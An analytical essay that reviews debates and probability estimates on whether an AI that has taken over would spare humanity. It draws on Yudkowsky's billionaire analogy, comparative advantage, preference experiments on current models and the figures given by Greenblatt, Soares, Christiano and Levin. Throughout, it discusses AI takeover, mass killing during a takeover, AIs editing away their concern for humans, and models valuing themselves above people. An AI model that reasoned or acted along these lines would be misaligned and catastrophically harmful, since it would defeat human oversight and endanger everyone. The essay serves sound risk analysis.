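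The reader who proposed the units of value expected that if some regard for humans did survive in an AI that took over, it would nearly always lead to crude simulated people who praised the AI's work around the clock. The commenter who wrote about peaches suggested that an AI might just as easily have a small wish to make Earth's economy grow, save its ecosystem or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant, and kill everyone in the process.

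A stronger concern doesn't help in these cases. An AI that set aside a thousandth of its resources for human approval, a million times more than it needed to spare everyone, would have a million times more to use on simulated praise. The test is whether the AI would accept a replacement for the humans who already exist. Parents who love a child don't want to exchange them for a happier one, because they care about that particular child. Christiano's cow example is meant to show that people have some of this concern for particular animals too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce an AI that would accept replacements.

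Greenblatt agrees that replacement would be a disaster, and he counts people as dead if an AI rewires them to approve of it or otherwise makes them very different without their informed consent. But he thinks motives that would lead to this are fairly unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably prefer something less specific than keeping today's humans in some peculiar state. He also says that even an AI with odd plans for Earth could keep the people alive somewhere else using few resources. That answer works less well for an AI whose odd plans are about the people than for one that wants the planet.

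### What current models' choices show

Researchers can already ask language models what they prefer. In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, for instance a 10 percent fall in global poverty or the gift of a horse. From many choices they computed utilities, numbers assigned so that a model tends to pick the outcome with the higher one. They concluded that the models had coherent values that went beyond parroting biases in their training data. They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between outcomes, and reported cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

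Later researchers have obtained similar rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes involving religion, animals, countries and policy. For each of the 28 combinations of model and subject, the researchers fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were right 94 percent of the time on average and 89 percent in the worst case, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the models do rank outcomes consistently. But the paper is mainly about a gap between these utilities and what the models go on to do.

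A different method also gives reason for caution about what models say they prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models a choice of actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred from their choices how each model traded one kind of outcome against another. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. An AI's statement that it would give up a billionth of the universe for humanity is therefore weak evidence that it would.

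Telling a fixed share from a fixed value requires consistent amounts as well as a consistent ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models judge, for example, how much a given person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and looked for a single utility function that could reproduce the answers. They found large, persistent inconsistencies. The models were estimating somebody else's tastes in ordinary purchases, so the result doesn't directly concern their own values, but it suggests that a model's ranking can look orderly while the numbers behind it are unreliable.

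Some experiments come closer to testing a refusal to kill. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was decisively more utilitarian than the older GPT-4o on trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by an act that kills one. GPT-4o therefore seemed to have more of a rule against killing, but *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) attributes the difference to the prompt's wording. The original prompt asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), always offered the answers in the same order, and named the famous scenarios instead of describing them. With a prompt that controlled for the framing and the model's memory of the scenarios, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 percent of the time, as the reasoning models did. A rule that disappears when someone rephrases the question would be poor protection, though agreeing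 to kill one person to save several is very different from agreeing to kill everyone to gain more stars.

Together, these experiments show that current models have fairly stable rankings of outcomes, some of which favour people, and that the models' behaviour only partly follows from these rankings. They don't show what kind of concern is involved. Both AIs in the worked example would give up a million stars to keep humans alive, and they would choose differently only if it took more than 8 million. A better experiment would offer a model the same trade at very different levels of wealth. The most it would give up should grow with its wealth if it is willing to spend a fixed share on humans, and stay the same if it places a fixed value on them. To detect a concern for something close to humans, the experiment would also have to offer replacements, such as edited copies of people that are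 happier and use fewer resources than the originals.

Even a clear result would apply only to the model as it was when tested. A superintelligence would probably examine its own motives, and it might keep some and change others. One commenter expects it to rework its idea of niceness into a form that fits better with its other aims but is worthless to humans. Greenblatt's thought that reflection favours less specific aims is more hopeful, because reflection would then weaken strange fixations on people. But it could weaken a protective motive just as much if that motive covered only humans, so his hope depends on the AI starting with something broader, such as respect for any agent that already exists.

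An AI could also change its motives deliberately. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* points out that an AI torn between kindness and convenience could edit itself so that it was no longer tempted to take what weaker beings have, which the Factorio player couldn't do. It could equally edit out the kindness, or build a successor without it. The system that decides how hot to let Earth get may come many generations after any model researchers have tested.

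## Judging the comparison with a billionaire

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that a superintelligence might not spare humans even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources, in a Twitter thread that MIRI republished. He compared the superintelligence with Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH and whose wealth he put at $170 billion. Earth receives 4.54 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's wealth is $77.18. Arnault won't send you $77.18 if you ask, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be just as unwilling to leave Earth its sunlight.

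The calculation applies a share of the AI's income to Arnault's wealth, but this makes no real difference. If his wealth earned 5 percent a year, the matching request would be for $3.86 a year, and a promise to pay that every year is worth about $77 today at the same rate. Counting everything the AI could ever reach, instead of the Sun alone, changes the result more. A month's delay, at 1 in 60 billion, then corresponds to asking Arnault for about $2.80.

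### The claim Yudkowsky was answering

Yudkowsky was replying to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of them say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big, even if they don't care about people. He answers that leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight would still give the AI slightly less energy for its other goals. Unless it cares about something on Earth, it has no reason to accept that loss.

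He calls the analogy narrow, and says he isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and whether he wants to matters far more than his wealth. Even if he spent all his money on random things, $77 at a time, he could pay for only 2.2 billion of them. There are many more possible uses for $77 than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

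The argument is therefore about an indifferent AI, and it works for that case. It isn't meant to show what an AI that cares slightly about people would do. Yudkowsky also thinks that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, which is a small fraction of even the sunlight that reaches Earth.

That seems wrong if the AI cares only slightly about humans. More resources can't create a motive to spare them, but they can make a very weak motive sufficient. Keeping everyone alive takes about 800 gigawatts, or 5 millionths of Earth's sunlight. If an AI had only Earth's sunlight and set aside a billionth of it for humans, it would fall short by a factor of nearly 5,000. If it had the Sun's whole output, a billionth would be far more than enough.

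Several people commenting on MIRI's post wished that Yudkowsky had answered Christiano instead of the accelerationists. One of them recalled an earlier version in which Yudkowsky argued that Bill Gates gives money away, but for his own purposes and by his own values, so he still won't give it to you. Yudkowsky switched to Arnault because he expected readers to fixate on Gates's philanthropy. The Gates version is more relevant to slight concern, because it is about who benefits when the rich agent is generous.

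### One request or eight billion

Arnault has a good reason to refuse, which the AI would lack. Giving $77.18 to each of the world's 8 billion people would cost him about $617 billion, more than three and a half times what he has, whereas the AI would need to spare only one Earth for all of humanity. The commenter who raised this point thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

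Another commenter replied that this assumes the AI would choose humans as its charity. He imagined people begging GPT-100, a distant descendant of today's models, to spare Earth. GPT-100 answers that if it gave them a planet, all the GPT-99s would want one too, then the GPT-98s, and so on, and that those models contributed far more to its existence than humans did. It adds that if it felt charitable, it would rather help some nearby GPT-89s that had fallen on hard times.

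How much this matters depends on the number of claimants and on what each one needs. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for all of them together could accept 60 one-month delays, so a few hundred equally deserving claimants would be too many. But a retired model can be kept as a stored file, so it doesn't need a planet. Others in the thread pointed out that humans also have an unusual claim, because they started the process that led to the AI and they already exist. An indifferent AI would give no weight to any of this and would refuse even a single claimant.

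### Refusing a gift and taking a living

Asking Arnault for $77 is asking for something new, whereas people already live on Earth's sunlight. One commenter on MIRI's post proposed a closer comparison. You start a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your will and grows it until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, though he accepted that a superintelligence might not.

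Whether the change of example helps depends on the AI's motives. To an indifferent AI, sunlight that people depend on is no different from sunlight that goes into empty space. An AI with even a mild reluctance to harm people would see a great difference, as would most humans, who feel free to refuse to give a stranger money but not to rob the stranger. Yudkowsky's example overstates how likely such an AI is to refuse.

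Courts and police would stop Arnault from taking your $77, so the fact that he leaves people's savings alone is poor evidence that he would do so if nobody could stop him. Nobody could stop a dominant AI, and although competing AIs might enforce rules on one another, those rules wouldn't necessarily protect humans. The pension example has the same weakness, because we guess what Arnault would do from watching people who live under laws and care about their reputations.

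### What Arnault gives away

Arnault does give money away. Commenters on MIRI's post mentioned donations towards rebuilding Notre-Dame and to French food kitchens, and one gave a rough estimate of $100 million for his total giving. That would be 0.06 percent of $170 billion, enough to grant 1.3 million requests for $77, but only about a cent each if divided among everyone alive. Another commenter observed that anyone who expected so rich a man to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right.

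The general claim that rich agents don't give away tiny shares of their wealth is false, at least for humans. Arnault gives away a share more than a million times larger than the one in Yudkowsky's example. But his giving doesn't show that any particular person will receive some of it. He gave to a cathedral and food kitchens, which the commenter who invented GPT-100 dismissed as the elite's usual way of signaling status. If that is his motive, his giving is little reason to expect the same from a dominant AI, which has no peers to impress.

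Arnault's record is mildly encouraging about an AI that cares slightly about humans, because it shows that someone whose main business is something else can still fund a small interest. But it gives no reason for optimism about an AI that would rather use the resources for something that merely resembles humans.

### Paying for sunlight through trade

Yudkowsky compares humans trading with the AI for sunlight to someone trying to raise $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo cookie. The cookie might be worth more than $77 to Arnault, but he won't pay that much if he can get one for less elsewhere. Humans would likewise have to offer the AI something that it couldn't make or obtain for less than the sunlight was worth to it.

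Believers in trade usually answer with comparative advantage, a principle of the economist David Ricardo. It says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. In the time it takes to make a hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns but Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania should focus on hotdogs. If it makes 45 and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries get what they want, and Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade saves Freedonia an hour even though Sylvania is slower at making both goods.

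The theorem compares trading with being left alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem doesn't rule out a third possibility, in which one side gains even more by killing the other and taking its things. Suppose Freedonia could save one hour of work by trading with Sylvania, but two by seizing its land. It would then gain more by conquest than by trade, unless the fighting took up the extra hour.

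*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, concludes that Ricardo's theory never applied to horses, because they didn't agree to trade with their owners and couldn't leave. The post describes an imaginary evil twin of Ricardo, in whose model England's dictator conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. The dictator would still divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese would get only what he chose to give them.

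Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the labour of the people living there wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Someone quoted in *Comparative advantage and AI* wrote that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans, and the reply called this "wildly mistaken". If the reply is right, the example is more worrying, because Europeans took the land despite the trade.

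#### Earning enough to live on

Even an AI that respected property and hired people might not pay them enough to survive. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize total output. It doesn't determine what anyone gets paid, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains.

An AI that wanted only output would keep a person fed if their work was worth more than whatever its machines could do with the power from solar panels on the land that grows their food. As a rough estimate, a good maize harvest of 10 tonnes per hectare supplies about half a watt of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, so feeding one person takes about 200 square metres. Ordinary solar panels on that land might supply 8 kilowatts, which is 80 times the power a human body uses. Better panels and machines would raise the value that the person's work has to exceed, while more efficient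 ways of making food would lower it.

Economists and their readers have argued over the same problem using horses. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quoted an account of how tractors and other engines reduced the need for draft horses, many of which were slaughtered for meat. Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) addresses the worry that the same could happen to people. Tabarrok had argued that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all mental work) would not make human labour worthless, and readers asked why horses' comparative advantage hadn't saved them.

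*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* has three replies. Engines could replace horses completely, but AIs can't replace people completely. Unlike horses, people can use new technology and capital to become more productive. People also own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. These are reasonable points about an economy that humans still control. After a takeover, people no longer own the AIs and may have no capital to work with, so only the first reply still applies.

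Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) predicts that scarce computing power will make machines specialise, so that people can move into work requiring judgement or physical presence. But this scarcity can also harm people, because an AI that is short of computing power will want more energy and land to produce it, and people are using both.

#### The cost of fighting

One critic of MIRI's post defended trade without relying on Ricardo. The critic argued that people would fight hard against an AI that wanted to take them apart for their atoms, and that the AI would also have to overcome the laws and norms that protect them. Other agents, including other AIs, might stop trusting it. Since plenty of other matter could replace those atoms, the critic thought a rational AI might find the gain too small to be worth even a little trouble.

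A defender of Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence might spread a disease or cell-sized machines that killed everyone before anyone knew they were under attack. With such technology, the AI would lose almost nothing by fighting humans. Neither of them could show how likely that technology is.

The critic's argument is strongest before a takeover, when people can still fight back and the AI still has others to deal with. It is much weaker when extinction would be a side effect of the AI's building. In that case the AI gains about a month's head start rather than the atoms in a few billion bodies, and it can do so by continuing to build, without attacking anyone. By then, a dominant AI has already defeated any resistance.

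Trade alone therefore gives people little protection from an indifferent AI. Trade could help a little if the AI cared slightly about them, because anything useful they produced would partly make up for the resources it gave up by sparing them. But the AI would have to want a fair deal. Another commenter asked how anyone could respect the property rights of dogs when nobody could confirm that a dog hadn't been cheated in a sale.

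### How people treat animals

Humans already have roughly as much power over other species as an AI would have over humans after a takeover. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares uses cows to answer people who expect an AI to keep humans because they are useful. He says that people keep cows largely because they can't yet turn the same matter into something they like better, and that the number of cows might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. He thinks a capable AI would likewise take people apart as soon as it could use their atoms to make better trading partners, or machines that needed no payment.

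Usefulness stopped protecting horses when engines arrived, but a fairly minor human fondness for them has kept millions in existence. One commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* put the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million more recently. Soares agrees that horses are still around because some people care about them and enjoy having them.

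Christiano thinks people would pay for many minor concerns like this. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. He says most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, on not killing people they mostly don't care about, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth would be $100,000 a year by his figure, which is less than a decent zoo costs to run.

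National parks look like a good example. Earth has only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the solar system's planets, and one commenter on MIRI's post guessed that parks take up at least as large a share of Earth's land. Someone objected that people mostly set aside land of little economic value, and someone else replied that many American parks are near large cities, where the land could earn a lot. For an AI that has just taken over, Earth is more like the city than the wilderness, because all the AI's factories are there. By the time it has settled other stars and Earth is more like a very remote park, it will already have decided whether people live.

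The killing of tens of billions of farm animals a year is evidence against all this. It still fits Christiano's view that people kill cows for a meaningful gain but wouldn't for a tiny one. Suppose someone would give up 1 percent of their income rather than stop eating meat. A month's delay would take a share of the AI's resources 600 million times smaller than that. If the AI judges sacrifices by their share of what it has, a person can refuse to give up meat and still care about animals far more than the AI would need to care about humans to accept the delay.

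The species that people have wiped out without meaning to are harder to explain away, because some would surely have cost very little to save. They died out partly because nobody noticed what was happening, a mistake an AI might not make. They also died out because the people who cared about them weren't the ones who would have had to give something up to save them. A farmer who drains a pond gains a field, while anyone who would miss the frogs may live hundreds of miles away. A dominant AI that cared slightly about frogs would itself weigh the gain of the field against the loss of the frogs.

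People also tend to protect species and landscapes rather than individual animals. A park can count as a success even if some of its deer are shot every winter, and horses survived as a species although many of those alive when tractors arrived were slaughtered. Soares adds that humans preserving nature might change it deeply to suit their own tastes, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that protected humanity in the same way might keep a few thousand people, alter them to its liking, and let the other eight billion die.

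## Estimating the chance that one dominant AI spares humans

A dominant AI can't lose its position by waiting a month, so slight concern has its best chance here. People would still survive only if all of the following were true:

1. The AI has some reason to keep people alive, either its own concern or a reward it expects from someone else.
2. It is patient enough to accept a short delay.
3. It acts on aims that make up only a billionth of what it wants.
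4. It didn't kill people to gain power or to keep it.
5. None of its other aims calls for harming them.

If each of the five conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be 59 percent. The conditions aren't independent, because an AI that cared strongly about people would also be less likely to kill them while gaining power.

The most disputed condition is whether the AI would care about humans at all. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might leave AIs with about as much regard for humans as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took trivial resources and carried no risk. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects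 and grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes added that developers able to give an AI real concern for people would probably also have prevented the takeover, so a takeover suggests that the AI lacks this concern. Greenblatt replied that a small preference of this kind is reasonably likely to appear by default, even if developers do only as much alignment work as their business requires.

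The AI also has to be extremely patient. Suppose it values everything a little less for each year it has to wait. It will accept a month's delay for a concern worth a billionth of its aims only if the yearly discount is below about 1.2 parts in 100 million. Such an AI would value something 50 million years away more than half as much as the same thing today. An AI that plans to settle distant galaxies might well be that patient.

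Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of the value would be gone by the time they won, and more likely to accept deals from humans. But this applies only to very impatient AIs. An AI that discounts the future by 1 percent a year loses just 3 percent of the value if a takeover lasts three years, so it still has good reason to try. Yet once it had won, it would care far too little about humans to accept a month's delay to spare them.

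Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably act on a tiny aim if it knew it had one. John Clark Levin, in his 2026 LessWrong post, doubts that a rogue AI would be that rational. He writes that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or openly malicious persona, and he expects some of this to persist in much more capable systems. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself. Today's models may be a poor guide to a system that can defeat all of humanity, but the argument that slight concern would lead an AI to spare humans depends on the AI comparing gains and losses sensibly.

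### Killing during a takeover

Once an AI has won, sparing people only delays its plans. While it is still fighting for power, sparing them may reduce its chance of winning, and even a small reduction is a far greater loss than a month's delay.

Let p be the AI's chance of winning if it spares people, and q its chance if it kills them. Count everything it would win as 1, and let f be the value it places on human survival. If it spares people, they live whether or not it wins, so it can expect p + f. If it kills them, it can expect only q. It therefore spares them if

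f > q − p

Suppose releasing a deadly pandemic would raise the AI's chance of winning from 90 to 91 percent. That gain of one hundredth is ten million times as large as a concern for humans of one billionth. It is also ten times as large as a concern of one thousandth, the level above which Greenblatt calls a motive large, so even an AI with that much concern would release the pandemic. He thinks the AI would avoid many deaths of this kind only if human survival were something like one of its top priorities.

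So slight concern can stop an AI from killing people during a takeover only if killing them gives it almost no advantage. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. In the discussion of his notes, he said he found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Others objected that coup leaders need people to rule, whereas an AI doesn't. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few citizens. One commenter replied that even those rulers avoid mass murder because other countries might stop buying their minerals, which wouldn't worry an AI trying to take over the world.

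An AI only slightly more capable than humanity has more reason to kill than a far more capable one. People could launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competing AI, and a commenter argued that releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt agreed that weaker AIs are more likely to kill large numbers of people. But he thinks an AI can often do better by gaining control slowly, because mass killing would provoke a stronger response while people could still fight back. His example is AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, in which killing people at the end barely changes the AI's chance of taking over. The AI may also want human allies for a while.

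Another commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion deaths at first, and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. Such a war would still be a catastrophe, and an AI's slight concern for humans couldn't prevent it.

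The chance that a dominant AI spares humans therefore depends heavily on how it became dominant. If it pulled far ahead of everyone before it acted, killing people would have added very little to its chance of winning. An AI that won narrowly might have killed billions of people before winning, even if it has no rivals now.

The AI might also kill people to keep power if, as Soares expects, that is easier than watching them. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that several superintelligent police for every human wouldn't need much more energy than the humans' own bodies do. The police would also be copies of machines the AI had already built for other purposes. This seems a good answer for an AI that already has a large industry, but an AI that has only just taken power may not have enough machines.

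### Greenblatt's estimate of September 2025

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. All his probabilities assume a takeover happens. He excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour, and cases where uploads or other digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

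He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that something prevents such a motive from being enough:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

He rounds this to a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also thinks there is about a 30 percent chance of a large motive, which would usually overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15 percent. The chance of success then becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent. The possibility that the AIs don't want fast expansion raises it slightly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

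He expects industrial expansion to kill about 30 percent of people on average. The 15 percent chance of extinction contributes 15 percentage points, cases in which a large fraction dies but some survive add about 7, and cases with fewer deaths add roughly another 7.

The other causes of death are the takeover itself and motives that directly favour harming people. An AI might have acquired a strange aim involving humans during training, or someone might pay it to carry out a threat against them, which Greenblatt thinks would probably be worse than death.

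| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| A motive to harm people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, counting extinction |

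The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. He then estimates that about 35 percent of people die in the cases without extinction. That adds 26 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35) and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

The 35 percent is consistent with his other figures. He estimates that if extinction doesn't happen, industrial expansion would kill about 16 percent of people on average and the takeover about 21 percent. Motives to harm people might add 3 percent. If these risks are independent, the share of people who survive is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64 percent, so 36 percent die.

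By these estimates, slight concern offers only limited protection. Even if it always stopped industrial expansion from killing anyone, the takeover and the motives to harm people would still kill about 30 percent of humanity on average, and the chance of extinction would still be about 9 percent.

Greenblatt's estimate covers several AIs as well as one, and he gives no separate estimate for a single dominant AI. One reason he gives why a small motive to spare humans might fail is an industrial race that the AIs can't stop. If the race accounted for half of the 20 percent chance he gives to such a failure, removing it would raise the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68 to about 77 percent. He also thinks that many rogue AIs would make a mass killing during the takeover more likely. With a single AI, there would probably be fewer deaths during the takeover, because fewer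 attempts could go wrong.

#### Earlier and later figures

Greenblatt has changed his estimates several times. In a comment under Soares's 2023 post, he gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. In a later, undated edit, he changed the comment to give about a 40 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than half of humanity and a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent.

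He became more pessimistic again after publishing the Redwood Research notes. In a comment under them, posted by 7 January 2026, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, at perhaps 35 percent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. He said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change.

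It is unclear whether the 25 percent in that comment covers extinction from all causes or only from industrial expansion. If it covers all causes, it matches his September figure. If it covers only expansion, it replaces the earlier 15 percent and raises the chance of extinction from all causes to about a third. Expected deaths would then be just under 60 percent, if his other figures stay the same.

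### Payment from outside

Greenblatt's 85 percent reflects both the AI's own concern for people and the chance that someone else would reward the AI for keeping them alive. When a commenter asked how much each contributed, he guessed that such trade accounted for 60 percent of his estimate and the AI's own concern for 40 percent.

In the simplest case, the AI later meets aliens who are willing to trade for living humans. In acausal trade, two agents who can never communicate each work out what the other wants and provide some of it, expecting the other to reason the same way and reciprocate.

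A civilisation elsewhere might also run simulations in which AIs wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and reward the AIs that treat their creators kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. In his reply to Soares, Christiano says humans would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, and gives this kind of simulation as an example of how they might make that trade.

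All of this depends on the AI caring about such rewards, and Greenblatt admits it might not. He also thinks most potential buyers might have better uses for their resources. But sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny fraction of these buyers could provide enough.

In his comment, posted by January 2026, he gave about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, which would cover a delay of about half a year. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would make it worth spending that much, provided the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

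The difference between those figures shows how much his optimism depends on trade. If outside payment is impossible and a small motive still fails 20 percent of the time, the AI's own concern gives people a 28 percent chance (0.35 × 0.80) of surviving industrial expansion, compared with his September estimate of about 70 percent.

#### What a buyer might want

Even a generous buyer may not want living humans. A commenter in the same discussion compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which says that believing in God is worth it because the possible reward is so great. The usual objection to the wager is that there could be many gods who want different things. Similarly, some buyers might want humans to keep their freedom and their own star system, while others might study humans and prefer untouched stored copies to people who had spent millions of years under poor conditions.

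When the AI has to decide, it may not know whether aliens exist or what they want. The commenter argued that stored copies of people would give it the most options, since it could sell them to the widest range of buyers and later rebuild the people and their surroundings if someone asked.

Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered as bad as death. He thinks buyers would probably want to satisfy people's own preferences, and that keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources. He accepts that uploads nobody ever runs are effectively dead, but thinks running some of them would take so few resources that any motive would be enough.

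An AI could scan everyone and still keep the originals in shelters, so the commenter's point about options holds even if nobody dies. But someone would have to value the originals enough to justify the extra delay. An AI that didn't itself care about humans would shelter them only if it expected some buyers to want living people and not just copies.

The reader who doubted that concern could survive a takeover was also much less optimistic about trade. They gave about a 1 percent chance that the AI would care about people because of its training, and another 1 percent chance of payment from humans in other branches of reality who had kept control of their AIs. Possible payment from aliens raised the total to at most 10 to 15 percent. For that payment to matter, a fair number of aliens would have to miss humans in particular, even if a trillion other happy beings existed instead. At 15 percent,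 Greenblatt's first calculation would give only a 12 percent chance that a small motive to spare humans exists and is enough.

### Soares's reply

Soares gives no probability of survival. In his response to Greenblatt's notes, he said they agreed on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. He doubted that the AI was as likely to sell backups of people to aliens as Greenblatt seemed to think. He also expected most ways of doing this to involve something most people would call death.

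Greenblatt and Soares disagree partly about what counts as dying. Greenblatt would count it as survival if an AI destroyed someone's body but kept a scan, and aliens revived the person billions of years later, provided the person accepted this on reflection. Soares asks what happens if the AI sells several copies, or if the aliens distort the person's mind first. He treats such cases as too exotic to mention in a basic warning about the danger.

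The other part is whether the AI itself cares about humans. Soares told Christiano in 2023 that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he fears, based on his arguments in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, that the AI would build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival. He also said that he hadn't thought much about the exact outcome and wasn't claiming to be confident that humanity would be left without even a small future.

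### Levin's estimate

Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of humans alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures don't assume a takeover. If there is one, he puts expected deaths at about 89 percent of the population.

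He doesn't show how he gets from one to the other, but this calculation gives the same result:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 0.89

It assumes that half of humanity dies in the middle group and leaves out the 63 percent. If Levin worked it out this way, he assumed that no AI takes over in any case where nearly everyone lives. That would rule out the case in dispute, in which an AI takes over and then spares people. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, expected deaths after a takeover would fall to 33/47, or 70 percent.

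Levin gives reasons to think such takeovers are rare. People would fight rather than wait for the oceans to boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to defeat them without killing them, but too little to protect them from its factories afterwards. He also expects armies, hospitals and power grids to keep deaths low until those systems fail, when deaths could rise very suddenly.

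He makes a similar point with a comparison to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers. But this doesn't refute Greenblatt's estimate that half of humanity would die on average, because an even chance of killing everyone or nobody gives the same average.

The argument about resistance is strongest for an AI that is still fighting for control. A dominant AI doesn't need to exterminate people who can't threaten it, and one that cared slightly about them could shelter them or keep hospitals running. Levin's argument is therefore more about how often an AI could become dominant without mass killing than about what it would do afterwards.

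### Comparing the estimates

Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a probability "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". This is the probability that billions die, not the expected share of humanity killed. If every takeover killed 30 percent of people, the chance of billions of deaths would be 100 percent, but expected deaths would be 30 percent of humanity.

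| Estimate | What it measures | Conditional on | Figure | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance of billions of deaths | Takeover by one or more AIs | About 50% | Powerful AIs may fight one another |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Chance of extinction | Takeover by one or more AIs | About 25% | AIs care slightly or expect payment |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Expected share of people who die | Takeover by one or more AIs | About 50% | Slight concern usually stops expansion from killing people, but not the takeover |
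| Greenblatt, by January 2026 | Chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity | Takeover by one or more AIs | About 35% | Outside payment is likelier than the AI's own concern |
| Levin, 2026 | Chance of extinction or a tiny remnant | Not conditional on takeover | 29% | AIs that defeat humanity seldom leave most people alive |
| Levin, 2026 | Expected share of people who die | Takeover | About 89% | Takeovers that spare nearly everyone hardly ever happen |

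None of these figures is for a single dominant AI. Christiano's would probably be lower in that case, because there would be no fighting between AIs, which he considers the most likely cause. Two other causes that he considers more likely than complete indifference would remain: killing by weak AIs during the takeover, and aims that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

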